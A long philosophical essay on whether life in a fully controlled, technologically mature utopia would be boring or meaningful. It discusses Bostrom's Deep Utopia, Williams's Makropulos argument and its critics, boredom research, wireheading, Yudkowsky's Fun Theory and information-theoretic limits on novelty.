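# What people would do and value in a fully controlled, predictable universe

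## The question, and what a fully controlled universe would be

A fully controlled universe is an environment engineered so that nothing important happens in it against the wishes of the people who live there. No such place exists, but economists, novelists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1920s about what people would do in one and whether their lives would be worth having. The question concerns a civilisation that has already managed the hard part, which is to survive, avoid wrecking itself with its own inventions (the danger philosophers call existential risk), and put its politics into decent order.

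A woman in such a universe might have lived for three hundred years. She wakes up fit, because machines exercised her muscles while she slept. She has no bills and no illnesses. In the morning she practises a cello suite she has been working on since the spring, although she could have the skill written straight into her brain before breakfast. At lunch a friend tells her about a quarrel and she gives advice, knowing that a machine would give better. In the afternoon she watches her district's football team lose. In the evening another friend sings some new songs to twenty people in a small room, although a machine could have written better ones within minutes. She has had more than a hundred thousand days like this, with nothing going badly wrong, and tomorrow will be no different.

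The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the possibilities of the overnight exercise and the skill written into the brain in his book *Deep Utopia*, according to Hammerton's (2024) review. The three hundred years matter too, because Yudkowsky (2009), in *31 Laws of Fun*, advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, rather than the moment when the good news arrives. The promise of never working again delights an exhausted peasant, but never working might not be so much fun two months later.

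### Control, prediction and the solved world

Control is the power to decide what happens, or at least what is allowed to happen. Full control cannot mean that every wish comes true, because some wishes conflict. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. No amount of control will satisfy both. Full control has to mean, more modestly, that disease, accident and violence no longer befall people who don't want them, and that the remaining disappointments are ones people accepted when they chose to race yachts or follow a football team.

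Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows. A mature civilisation could still be at war or under a tyrant. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) focuses on a well-governed world at technological maturity where practical problems no longer need human effort, which Bostrom calls a solved world. Its inhabitants may well want more than they have, but they could not get more by working, because machines would do the work better and more cheaply. Bostrom told Greenberg that a civilisation could in principle get most of the way there without advanced AI, by writing separate software for each task, though he expects AI to be the actual route. He also supposes that human nature would become fully malleable, so that people could change what they enjoy and want as well as their surroundings.

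Predictability is how far someone can know outcomes in advance. It does not always come with control, though people often assume it does. A football referee controls the rules of a match and can stop play or send a player off, but at kick-off he knows no better than the crowd who will win. Astronomers know when an eclipse will start but cannot delay it. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. The person who wrapped a present knows what is in the box, while the person receiving it may not.

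The builders of a fully controlled universe could therefore script each life in detail, or they could choose good rules at the outset, apply the same rules to everyone and leave individual lives alone, which is what *31 Laws of Fun* recommends. Under the second arrangement, the woman's team can lose without the loss going against her wishes in the sense that matters, because she wanted a real match.

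In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society that understands genes and training perfectly. It might still get only odds for a baseball game, such as 78.6% for the Red Sox, because its model cannot predict which way a gust of air will go. A civilisation that controls its weather could remove the gusts as well, so whether a match there has an uncertain result would depend partly on what the builders decided to leave uncontrolled.

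### Four complaints

People who dislike the sound of the woman's life tend to call it boring without explaining further. They may mean that she would be bored, that nothing would surprise her, or that her effort would be redundant because no result depends on it. Or they may be thinking of her friend's songs, and suspect that art would lose its purpose without grief or injustice to respond to. These are different complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

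Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of being unable to engage with what one is doing. It depends only loosely on surprise. Someone who rolls a die all afternoon will get bored even though the throws are unpredictable, and people can happily reread a favourite novel when they already know the plot. Boredom also differs from monotony, which is actual sameness in a life or a world, whether or not anyone minds it. The difference would matter in practice at technological maturity, because people could presumably switch off the feeling without removing the sameness.

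Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review follows this to its conclusion. The inhabitants would know how to wirehead safely, that is, to produce pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the mind, without the events that normally cause it. The worst case is therefore permanent bliss. Alexander worries that they might feel happy and full of meaning and be mistaken, which is a concern about whether their feelings would be justified rather than a prediction of what they would feel. The best-known form of the boredom complaint is the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that an immortal life would go stale, and his readers need to keep asking which of these two kinds of claim he is making.

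Redundancy is different again, because it concerns results. A night guard in a warehouse is needed and bored. An amateur chess player is neither: her phone plays far better than she does, her games settle nothing, and she would not give up her Thursday evenings for anything. (Bostrom separates a shallow redundancy, where only paid work goes, from a deep one, where nearly all effort does.)

Part of the complaint about art is that songwriters would be redundant if machines wrote better songs. The machines' songs would still do for their audience whatever songs do. The rest of the complaint is about the audience. Even if every new song needed a human being to write it, a critic could still ask what songs were for in a world where hardly anyone had lost anything.

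Any of these complaints could be true of a life that is good on the whole. A universe with fewer surprises and no childhood leukaemia might be a great improvement, and Bostrom told Greenberg that removing the bad things in human and animal life would possibly be reason enough by itself. To show that life there would be bad overall, a critic needs a way to weigh what is missing against everything else. Hammerton faults *Deep Utopia* on this point, because Bostrom suggests that rich experience may make up for a shortage of meaning but does not defend any account of how much of one is worth how much of the other.

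Philosophers have three standard accounts of what makes a life good, and each would judge the woman's day differently. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of suffering, so for them a wireheaded day is better than the cello if it feels better. Desire theorists count getting what one wants, so they would need to know whether she wanted the bliss or the cello. Bostrom's malleable human nature poses a problem for them, since a person who can edit her desires can satisfy all of them by wanting only what she already has. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On that account her practice counts if it is an achievement, which depends on whether anyone can achieve something that a machine would have provided on request. Real positions are often mixtures. *Fun Theory*,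 a LessWrong wiki entry by lincolnquirk and Multicore, names love, learning, challenge and several other ingredients of a fulfilled life and warns against maximising any one of them. That sounds like an objective list, but the entry bases the list on what human beings would want to keep on reflection, which is closer to a desire theory.

### Earlier versions of the question

John Maynard Keynes came to the question through an economic forecast. His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) began as a 1928 lecture at a boys' school in Hampshire, according to The Japan Times (2024), and he revised it for two years. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would rise between four and eight times in a century. Barring important wars or population growth, he thought, the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly so. Evolution had shaped human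 instincts for that struggle, and Keynes asked what people would do once it ended. Mankind's "permanent problem", he wrote, would be how to use freedom from economic care to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He viewed the prospect with some dread, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week might put the problem off for a good while.

Keynes's evidence was thin. He pointed to the rich of his day, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at leisure, and to well-to-do wives whose money had taken away their traditional tasks. These people were idle while nearly everyone else worked, so they may be a poor guide to a society in which nobody has work to do. Keynes partly conceded this, since he felt sure that later generations would use their abundance quite differently.

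No one has run the experiment since, either. Bostrom told Greenberg that, as a rough estimate, people work perhaps 25% less than they did, and that they have taken most of their new wealth as consumption, much of it goods bought to outdo the neighbours. Keynes had already distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others, and he allowed that relative needs may be insatiable.

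George Orwell (1943), writing as John Freeman in a Christmas column for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, asked why writers who describe permanent happiness always fail. Dickens's Cratchits seem happy because they have enough to eat for once, and because Christmas comes only once a year. H. G. Wells's scientific utopias have abolished everything readers want abolished, but hardly anyone wants to live in them. Swift attacked human society powerfully, but the wise horses he admired are dreary, and descriptions of heaven are no more successful. Orwell suspected that people cannot describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, except by contrast. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He argued that the real objective of socialism was human brotherhood, not happiness, which might always remain a by-product.

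The dullness of fictional utopias is weak evidence that living in one would be dull, if either of two explanations is right. The first is that stories need trouble. *31 Laws of Fun* accepts that a real civilisation might choose to eliminate pain entirely, but holds that fiction cannot do the same. The second, which Bostrom offered Greenberg, is that people's projects and goals fit their current situation, so a life under very different conditions reads like somebody else's.

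In *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book of philosophical essays, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem asked what becomes of a civilisation once neither technology nor material shortage limits it. He considers in one chapter how close technology could bring a civilisation to omnipotence, and in the next whether people might settle for an imitation of omnipotence in "phantomatics", his word for virtual reality. Another chapter is about building whole new universes, including one with an afterlife. The first edition also had a chapter on art and technology, which the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski criticised severely and which later editions omit.

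Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, answered Orwell more directly. Yudkowsky (2008) began a series of short essays on what he called Fun Theory on 17 December 2008, and Yudkowsky (2009) ended it the following January with an index and a list of thirty-one rules for aspiring writers of utopias. In the essays he asks how much fun the universe holds and whether people would ever run out of it. He wrote them because critics use the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lives and the idea of a better future, and he thought people may lose the will to work for a better future if nobody can imagine one worth wanting. He also addressed believers who sometimes defend the world's flaws as necessary for freedom and self-reliance, replying that a benevolent designer who cared about those things could plainly have served them better. Each essay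 covers one condition of a life worth living, such as challenge or novelty, and the list condenses them into design advice.

*Deep Utopia* puts the question in its most extreme form. Bostrom had become famous for a book on how superintelligent AI might go wrong, and here he supposes that it goes right and asks, "What do we do all day?" As Hammerton describes the book, a fictional, older Bostrom lectures for a week, with one chapter for each day. The chapters include handouts and interruptions from students, and three friends who have gatecrashed the course debate it at the public baths. Bostrom defends no central thesis and hedges on several key questions. He also includes fables, one of them about a fox who wants to improve the world and isn't sure how. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander regrets that none of these stories seems to take place in utopia, and admits he is not sure he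 could write one that did, even after finishing the book.

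## Whether an endless, comfortable life becomes boring

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone with a human character who went on living would sooner or later end up like E.M., the heroine of a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. E.M., who has used many names with those initials, was given an elixir of life by her father when she was 42, and she has been 42 for three hundred years. By the time of the play she is bored, indifferent and cold. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the recipe while some older men protest.

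Williams's argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of desire. Most desires are conditional on being alive. A man wants his tooth filled because he expects to be around next week and doesn't want to be in pain, but he would cancel the dentist if he knew he would die tonight. A categorical desire doesn't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. For example, a woman's wish to see her daughter grow up is part of what she wants to be alive for. Williams thought that categorical desires explain why death is usually an evil for the person who dies, and why an endless life would be intolerable.

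He argues roughly that a person has something to live for only while she has categorical desires. Her character, meaning her basic aims, interests and attachments, determines which ones she has, and anyone with a character cares about some things and not others. If she lives forever and her character stays fixed, he thinks, everything that could happen to her and matter to someone like her will eventually have happened, and nothing else will interest her. If her character changes, she may find new things to live for, but she has no obvious reason now to look forward to them, because she cannot judge the new aims by her old ones.

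In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), a reply to Williams, the philosopher John Martin Fischer reads Williams as setting two conditions for an attractive immortality: the future person must really be me, and that person's life must connect suitably with the aims I have now. A change of character mainly threatens the second condition. E.M. at 900 could still be E.M. but live for things that E.M. at 42 would have despised. People often shorten the last step of Williams's argument to the claim that a changed person is no longer the same person, which leaves out the second condition.

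At 342, E.M. is hardly older than the woman with the cello and the losing football team, but their circumstances differ. Only E.M. has the elixir, so she lives among people who age and die, while the cellist's friends can be as old as she is. Williams rejected the suggestion that E.M. suffered because of chance features of her society or her psychology. He drew a broad conclusion from one fictional woman, and his critics have mostly attacked that inference.

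### Pleasures that come back

Williams asked his opponents to name something that would make boredom unthinkable, an activity certain to absorb a person forever. Fischer objects to both parts of this demand. He argues that an endless life could mix friendship, family, intellectual and artistic work, sport and the pleasures of the senses, much as a good mortal life does. Each of these might become boring if someone did it without a break, but that does not show that a life combining them would. He also argues that boredom does not have to be unthinkable. A mortal life can contain long stretches of boredom, and even of pain, and still be well worth living, and Fischer sees no reason to hold an endless life to a higher standard.

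Some philosophers have imagined eternity as endless intellectual inquiry. Williams also objected to this, arguing that a person who loses herself in inquiry forever has literally lost herself. Fischer thinks this confuses what an experience is about with whose experience it is. A mathematician absorbed in a proof is not thinking about herself, but she is still the one thinking, and she can look forward to doing it again tomorrow.

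Fischer's best-known contribution is a distinction between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures. Someone with a fear of heights who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that she can may be deeply satisfied and have no wish to climb it, or any other mountain, again. Fischer suspects that many pleasures are like this, particularly those of winning something or proving a point. Repeatable pleasures satisfy a person completely at the time, but she wants them again later. Fischer's examples include sex, fine food and wine, and beautiful music. Williams may have expected an endless life to become boring because he was thinking only of self-exhausting pleasures.

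Whether a pleasure stays enjoyable depends largely on how long people wait before repeating it, and an endless life leaves plenty of time for long gaps. Repeatable pleasures need suitable spacing, and mechanical repetition would spoil them, according to a summary of Fischer on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). A commenter on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, one of the Fun Theory essays, makes the same point about strawberries. Eating them every six months may never match the first time, but it isn't obvious that they keep getting worse.

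In a passage of *Deep Utopia* that Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten review, Bostrom says that enjoyment is more renewable than interest. A reader might permanently use up what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But someone who drinks a little over two cups of tea a day will reach her 162,330th on her two-hundredth birthday, and it may be worth no less to her than one she drank a century before. Alexander adds the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat who is probably pretty happy even though he does the same things every day: he reads the paper, drinks his tea, walks the dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen by the fire.

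A defender of Williams can accept all this and reply that people want tea if they are going to be alive to drink it, but hardly anyone stays alive for the sake of tea. Endless pleasant afternoons might spare E.M. her misery without giving her a reason to take the elixir again.

The reply has some force, but less than it seems to. Old people who have finished their life's work often want another summer in the garden, and nobody tells them they have misunderstood their own desires. If the prospect of many small pleasures can make someone want to go on living, it gives her something to live for, however philosophers classify the desire. Some of these desires are for other people's enjoyment. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish wanting a warm chocolate chip cookie for oneself from wanting one's child to enjoy one. The child can enjoy the cookie even if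 the parent has tired of them. Matthew Sternberg, who hosts a podcast on the philosophy of death, thinks the goods that survive repetition would make an immortal life worth living, but that it would lack many goods mortals enjoy.

Other critics deny that the big desires run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and asks whether she would ever finish or tire of learning. Philosophers have made the same case for love, friendship and self-improvement. (Whether new things to discover would run out is a separate problem from whether people would lose their appetite for them.) The article also considers whether people might forget having satisfied a desire and so be able to satisfy it again. At technological maturity they could presumably arrange to forget, which would keep the experience fresh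 but leave their lives as repetitive as before.

Changes in character are less of a problem than Williams thought. A girl of eight who wants only to be a goalkeeper has good reason to grow up, even though the woman she becomes may care about tax law and her children. People accept such gradual change all the time. Over ten thousand years it might produce someone the girl couldn't understand, and she may have no reason to want that person to exist. But she has reason to want the next few decades, and so will the person living at the end of them. No one along the way gains a reason to stop living. Williams could reply that this justifies only more life, never eternal life. He would be right, but people in a fully controlled universe would be choosing more life one stretch at a time.

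A. G. Gorman has probably given the best reply on Williams's side. Gorman reinterprets the argument, partly from Williams's other writings, so that it doesn't depend on holding immortal lives to a special standard. Gorman concedes that even this version supports only a weaker conclusion, which is that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

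How much that should worry anyone depends on whether the bet is reversible. E.M. could choose to die, and she did. If the people of a fully controlled universe can do the same, losing the bet means some decades of boredom; otherwise, Gorman's caution applies in full. People who have lost interest in everything sometimes regain it, so Williams's argument also requires the boredom to be permanent. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither Williams nor his opponents have firm grounds for their claims.

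### Boredom as a trait

In 2009, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew on psychology to argue that Williams was wrong about the cause of boredom. In their view, the chronic boredom that makes a whole life uninteresting is a trait of certain people and is not caused by repetition. E.M. may therefore have been someone who would have been bored in any circumstances.

Psychologists usually measure proneness to boredom with a questionnaire, the Boredom Proneness Scale. In *The bright side of boredom*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou (2014) argues that a boredom-prone person actually feels bored often and easily, rather than just being susceptible to boredom, and that this comes to affect how she sees the world. If so, two people could live the same comfortable life for three hundred years and only one of them would be bored.

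But the trait cannot be the whole explanation. Elpidorou, in *The Moral Significance of Boredom*, also says that with enough repetition nearly everything can strike people as boring, including their dearest possessions and relations. And the questionnaires compare people who have all lived for less than about a century. They can show that some people bear monotony better than others, but that is weak evidence about whether anyone could still bear it after ten thousand years.

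The trait view helps with Gorman's bet. If the traits that let someone enjoy a very long life are part of their personality, people might be able to find out beforehand whether they have them. If human nature were malleable, as Bostrom imagines, people who lacked these traits could acquire them.

### What boredom does, and an experiment with electric shocks

*Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (2022) describes boredom as a signal to explore, in which a person values her current activity less and becomes more sensitive to rewards in general. Having nothing to do is not enough to cause boredom, since people enjoy resting. E.M.'s problem is very close to boredom as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt understood it. He thought that a bored person is disconnected from her own desires and cannot care about what interests her, so her mind loses its liveliness (*Restorative justice as customized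 creativity*, 2024).

Two papers bear on whether comfort alone could cause boredom. *The meaning of boredom* (Uehara and Ikegaya, 2024) traces Europe's long interest in boredom to industrialisation, which freed a wealthy middle class from working all day. *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports eleven studies in which people typically did not enjoy spending six to fifteen minutes in a room with nothing to do but think.

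In the tenth study, 55 undergraduates first tried several sensations, including a mild electric shock, and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would pay to avoid feeling each one again. Forty-two of them said they would pay to avoid the shock. Each student then sat alone for fifteen minutes with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could press a button to shock themselves, and a computer counted the presses.

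According to Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, 25 of the 55 participants shocked themselves at least once, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most of them did so once or twice, but one student did so 119 times and another 190 times. Science News' *People will take pain over being left alone with their thoughts* reports that among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so aversive that it drove them to shock themselves.

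The data don't fit that conclusion well. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) found that 57% of the 42 students never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the fifteen minutes thinking. On average, the students in the shock study found this somewhat enjoyable and rated the shock only slightly unpleasant. When the 18 who had pressed the button gave their reasons, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects and four mentioned boredom. Most of the 18 had been having pleasant thoughts about friends, weekend parties or the beach. In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had at first expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that people did not enjoy it very much, even with time to choose their topics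 in advance.

Eder and colleagues then tested the escape explanation directly, in four experiments with 254 people. In the first, 70 participants had buttons for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 pressed something and most of those tried every button, whereas someone who only wanted relief from thinking should have chosen the weakest shock. Across the experiments, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not stop them from shocking themselves. The researchers attribute the shocks mainly to curiosity, which seems right. Boredom may also have played some part, because participants in the first experiment who shocked themselves more tended to rate the wait as more boring.

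Even on the original reading, the experiment has little to do with a world of free choice. The students had no phones, books or company, and somebody else had set the task. When Wilson's team let people watch television, play video games or read something they had chosen, they enjoyed it more than just thinking, and the inhabitants of a fully controlled universe could do all of those things. The students' behaviour is evidence against the idea that safety and comfort are enough even when there is nothing to do, but Williams's opponents never claimed that. The study also doesn't test the effects of repetition, because it lasted only fifteen minutes and nobody had been through it before. If anything, students who shock themselves once or twice and then stop look like people with one of Fischer's self-exhausting curiosities.

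### Removing the feeling

Technological maturity would allow a much simpler answer to Williams. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people could edit boredom out of their minds, or directly control when and how they feel it. The writer points out that people already manage their emotions, for instance by avoiding company that makes them miserable. Boredom was useful while it drove scientific progress, but in a world with little left to gain from more technology, it may cause more unhappiness than it prevents.

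Wireheading would go further and replace boredom with bliss. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss it just because today's approximations, such as drugs, are tawdry. Alexander imagines walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity and the ecstasy of a saint, then feeling a quite different blend in the afternoon.

People who used either technique would not be bored. That may not answer Williams, who was asking what E.M. had left to live for as well as how she felt. If she had nothing left to live for, not minding would not change that. Engineers could also give her new categorical desires, but this would raise the problem of the changed character again. Her character would change overnight instead of over centuries, without the gradual steps that make growing up acceptable.

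Elpidorou has a different reason for keeping boredom. According to *Boredom at the border of philosophy* (2023), he thinks people learn from boredom that what they are doing is not worthwhile, much as they learn from pain that they are injured, and that they discover what they value partly by finding some things dull. So a person should want to be bored at times, because otherwise she could spend her days on things that aren't worthwhile without noticing.

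Removing boredom would take away one of the ways a person finds out that she is wasting her time. A supporter of editing could answer that something in a fully controlled universe could watch for wasted years, just as a surgeon keeps a patient under anaesthetic safe by watching for damage. But a surgeon can see an injury without asking the patient what she cares about, while whether a decade of snooker is a waste depends on the player. Direct control over boredom looks better than removal on this point, provided she doesn't simply leave it switched off.

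A bored person's life can also have worth. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose argument appears in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, imagines that Mother Teresa had been bored by her work. He says her life would still have been significant because she helped so many needy people. If a bored life can be good, then a life free of boredom can presumably lack something, most obviously variety.

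*Utopic Nightmares* describes an extreme case, in which designers give everyone the best possible genes, the best possible upbringing and a perfectly arranged life, and end up with a society of people who are all functionally the same. The writer admits to some horror at this but suspects that it comes only from unfamiliarity. Several commenters disagreed. One thought that people enjoy having friends who are not clones of themselves. Another regarded existence in a steady state as equivalent to death, and would find it morally repugnant to modify his mind so that he no longer cared about learning new things. Removing boredom would not answer these commenters, because they object to the monotony itself.

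### Whether a taste for novelty is worth keeping

Yudkowsky makes the fullest case for minding monotony in *In Praise of Boredom*. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value, though he admits that making any such list is futile. He is interested less in the unpleasant feeling than in the standard behind it, which is roughly that an activity is new if one can learn something from it that one has not already learned. By this standard, playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers with slightly different colours is not new.

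Yudkowsky exempts two kinds of repetition from that standard. Some things, such as breathing and cell division, are so basic, or offer so few possibilities, that nobody could avoid repeating them, and other activities depend on them. Other things are so general that they leave an immense range of possibilities open, and they are bound up with a person's identity or values. For example, a scientist who grew tired of changing her beliefs in light of evidence, and decided to believe anything she read on an internet message board, would have become bored with the wrong thing. Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes, in the games, projects and ideas that fill a day.

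Yudkowsky illustrates this with what he calls a cute little nightmare. A conscious chess computer enjoys every game because each brings new opponents and positions. When it gains access to its own program, it sees itself running the same evaluation and the same sorting routine, move after move. He does not expect understanding to make life boring in this way. A mind that can edit itself could reasonably make itself not get bored by its own workings, just as people don't get bored by breathing.

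Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being would not necessarily keep seeking novelty, even though it needs to explore to find better ways of getting what it wants. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, for example, would look for better methods while searching was worthwhile, then use the best one repeatedly. Aliens without a human taste for novelty might play the most exciting level of the best video game for ever, and leave unconscious machines to search for a better one. He thinks people value a steady supply of new things for its own sake, although the taste first evolved because exploring was useful. If he is right, a civilisation that removed the taste would have little reason to restore it, which seems a good argument for caution even to someone unsure how much novelty matters.

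Bostrom's 162,330th cup of tea meets Yudkowsky's standard only if it supports something else, such as the conversation that goes with it, because the drinker learns nothing from it and, unlike breathing, it is avoidable. Alexander reports an idea from *Deep Utopia* that people who had exhausted art could adjust their sense of what is interesting and enjoy ever finer distinctions. That fits the standard even less well. Yudkowsky discusses aliens who avoid boredom because pixels of a slightly different shade count as new to them, and he says that human beings would find most of their civilisation boring. Bostrom expects something better than that even in a world that had stopped growing. He compares life there to a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns. Whether that life met Yudkowsky's standard would depend on whether people could learn anything from the patterns.

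Many of the essay's readers did not think it described them. One asked whether its idea of boredom was shared by humans in general or was only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and buy a new car for status rather than to learn from it. Another compared people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have each new Final Fantasy, and noted that bowling is very simple and a lot of people love it. A third pointed out that a musician who has spent a lifetime on one Bach partita, and can analyse it completely, does not lose interest in it.

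A commenter who took Yudkowsky's side answered that such lives vary more from year to year than they appear to, and that the people living them would find a world as static as a video game unbearable. That may well be true of many of them, and a musician may keep learning from a piece long after she has analysed it. But Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, and probably not how it works in human brains now. His case rests on what humans value, so if many people are content with bowling, he has described some people's values well but has not shown that the others are missing anything. Someone who considers learning good in itself would see a loss in the bowlers' lives. A hedonist would not, and neither would a desire theorist, as long as the bowlers want what they have.

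In a fully controlled universe the two groups could live side by side, as they do now, but they would have to agree on how to divide the resources. The commenter who brought up Mario Kart noticed that increasingly complex games would use more and more energy, and proposed an even split, so that the novelty-seekers could use up their half at an accelerating rate while the bowlers made theirs last.

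## Whether new things to learn and experience would run out

*In Praise of Boredom* defends a taste for novelty, but that taste would be a burden in a world with nothing new left in it. The novelty-seekers, with their half of the resources, might play every game worth playing long before the energy ran out. Some kind of repetition looks hard to avoid for anyone who lives forever, and the argument for this requires little more than counting.

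### Counting the states of a mind

Each bit of memory has two possible states, so n bits together have 2^n. Suppose n bits record everything about a mind at a given moment, including what it remembers. The mind has at most 2^n different states, so it must eventually repeat one. If it follows fixed rules and nothing reaches it from outside, it will then do exactly what it did last time and repeat the same loop forever.

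A mind with only 100 bits of memory has about 1.27 × 10^30 possible states. At a billion steps a second, it could run for about 40 trillion years before it had to repeat one (the universe is about 14 billion years old). Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so one more would give it 80 trillion years. Memory therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of lifespan, as Anders Sandberg (1998) worked out in a mailing-list message, *Re: Life in an Open Universe*. At the same speed, fewer than 400 bits would last 10^100 years, and a computer uses about 400 bits to store fifty letters of text.

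Any fixed amount of memory would eventually run out in an endless life. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: LANL Abstract*, asked whether someone who repeats the same thoughts to infinity is really alive. He concluded that living forever requires infinite memory hardware. Robert Bradbury replied that reliving an experience isn't much of a problem for someone who doesn't know they've had it before.

In *The Immortal's Dilemma*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks an immortal has two options, both unattractive. An immortal who stays within a fixed range of states will have the same experiences again and again without remembering them. One who keeps expanding that range will eventually have experiences so alien that the person who started out may have no reason to care about them. To estimate the human range generously, Schwitzgebel assumes a hundred trillion neurons, about a thousand times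 as many as people have, each with a hundred trillion distinguishable states in every ten-second moment. Even then, the number of possible experiences is finite, a 1 followed by 1.4 quadrillion zeros.

Schwitzgebel describes an immortal person living through the experiences of a seeming Aristotle and a seeming Gandhi. A commenter objected that an endless life need not include everything possible, just as the number 1.010011000111... goes on forever without settling into a repeating block and never contains a 9. Schwitzgebel agreed, but replied that the fewer states a person can visit, the sooner she has to start repeating them or become something else.

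Perry (2004), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, defends immortality and favours continued growth, but he worries about what he calls dilution, in which the record of a person's first century would shrink to a trillionth of everything she remembers. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who tried to show that life could last for ever, shared the concern and wrote, in a passage that Up@dawn 2.0 (2020) quotes, that immortality seems hardly worthwhile if one must erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. Perry proposes a timetable for reviewing the past, so that an immortal would still know where she came from, however strange she had become. If she spent half her reviewing time on her first century, a quarter on her second and so on, the fortieth would get about a three-hundredth of a second every hundred years. A more gradual formula gives the first century about 9% of the time and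 the fortieth 0.4%.

But the count is a poor guide to whether her life would go stale. A mileage counter with thirty digits, ticking over a billion times a second, would show a new number every time for about 30 trillion years, and nobody would want to watch it. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a library contains every possible book. Centauri Dreams' *Who Will Read the Encyclopedia Galactica?* (2015) notes that the logician W. V. Quine showed this library to be finite, and that most of its volumes are gibberish. Many of the readable ones would be the same novel with a different misprint. Schwitzgebel's total also includes trivial variations, since he counts a change in a single neuron as a new experience.

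Exact repetition would not obviously be a loss either. The commenter with the maths teacher thought that falling in love at a trillion years old would be worth just as much even if he had also fallen in love 500 billion years earlier. Schwitzgebel mentions a harder case, in which an acquaintance's mother, who had severe amnesia, kept begging to go to Las Vegas, saying she never got to go there anymore. He took her, and she begged to go again the day they got back. A second trip might have given her as much pleasure as the first, but few people would choose to live like that.

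### Novelty as learning

Yudkowsky's test of novelty, whether someone can still learn something from an activity, goes back to *Complex Novelty* (2008). The essay opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, who lives as software and has carved 162,329 table legs. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier he contributed to group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. Peer isn't bored, because he has made himself find the carving enthralling. Yudkowsky is still horrified, because Peer learned nothing from the last leg that he hadn't already learned from the others.

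Some readers took Peer's side. One imagined him finding something crawling in the wood of the 89,402nd leg and having to revise his whole theory of table legs. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to carve even four legs to make a table. A third pointed out that Peer still has harder things to do, and took up woodwork only because a program changes his vocation at random.

Yudkowsky's own example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving her first cube can discover that a sequence of moves may swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. Her second cube may still be difficult, but it won't give her those ideas again, and a bigger cube probably won't offer anything as fundamental. Yudkowsky says that learning is fun but uses up fun, because nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. (He tried his own childhood cube on and off for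 months before a library book showed him that somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in an unsolvable position.)

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a way to measure this. A person who understands some data can describe it more briefly, because she can leave out whatever her model lets her work out. Schmidhuber equates interest with compression progress, which is the number of bits saved when a better model replaces the old one:

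interest = (length of the data under the old model) − (length of the same data under the new model)

Suppose a woman watches a distant light and writes 1 for each second it is on and 0 for each second it is off. After about twelve days she has a million digits.

If the light never goes off, "a million ones" describes the whole record. She had guessed as much in the first minute, so further study can't shorten her description. If somebody tosses a coin every second to decide whether the light is on, every second brings a small surprise, but she will almost certainly need about a million bits however long she studies the record. If somebody is instead using the light to send a novel in Morse code, she notices that the flashes come in two lengths, then that certain groups recur, then that the groups spell English words. By the end she can often guess the second half of a sentence from the first.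 Each discovery shortens her description of digits she had already written down, and by Schmidhuber's measure those are the interesting moments.

Yudkowsky calls an insight deep if it makes many later problems easier. In terms of the measure, such an insight saves bits in many places at once. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes a passage in which Schmidhuber describes at least two ways of having fun. One is to find a better compression of data one already has. The other is to act so as to produce more data, and then learn to compress it.

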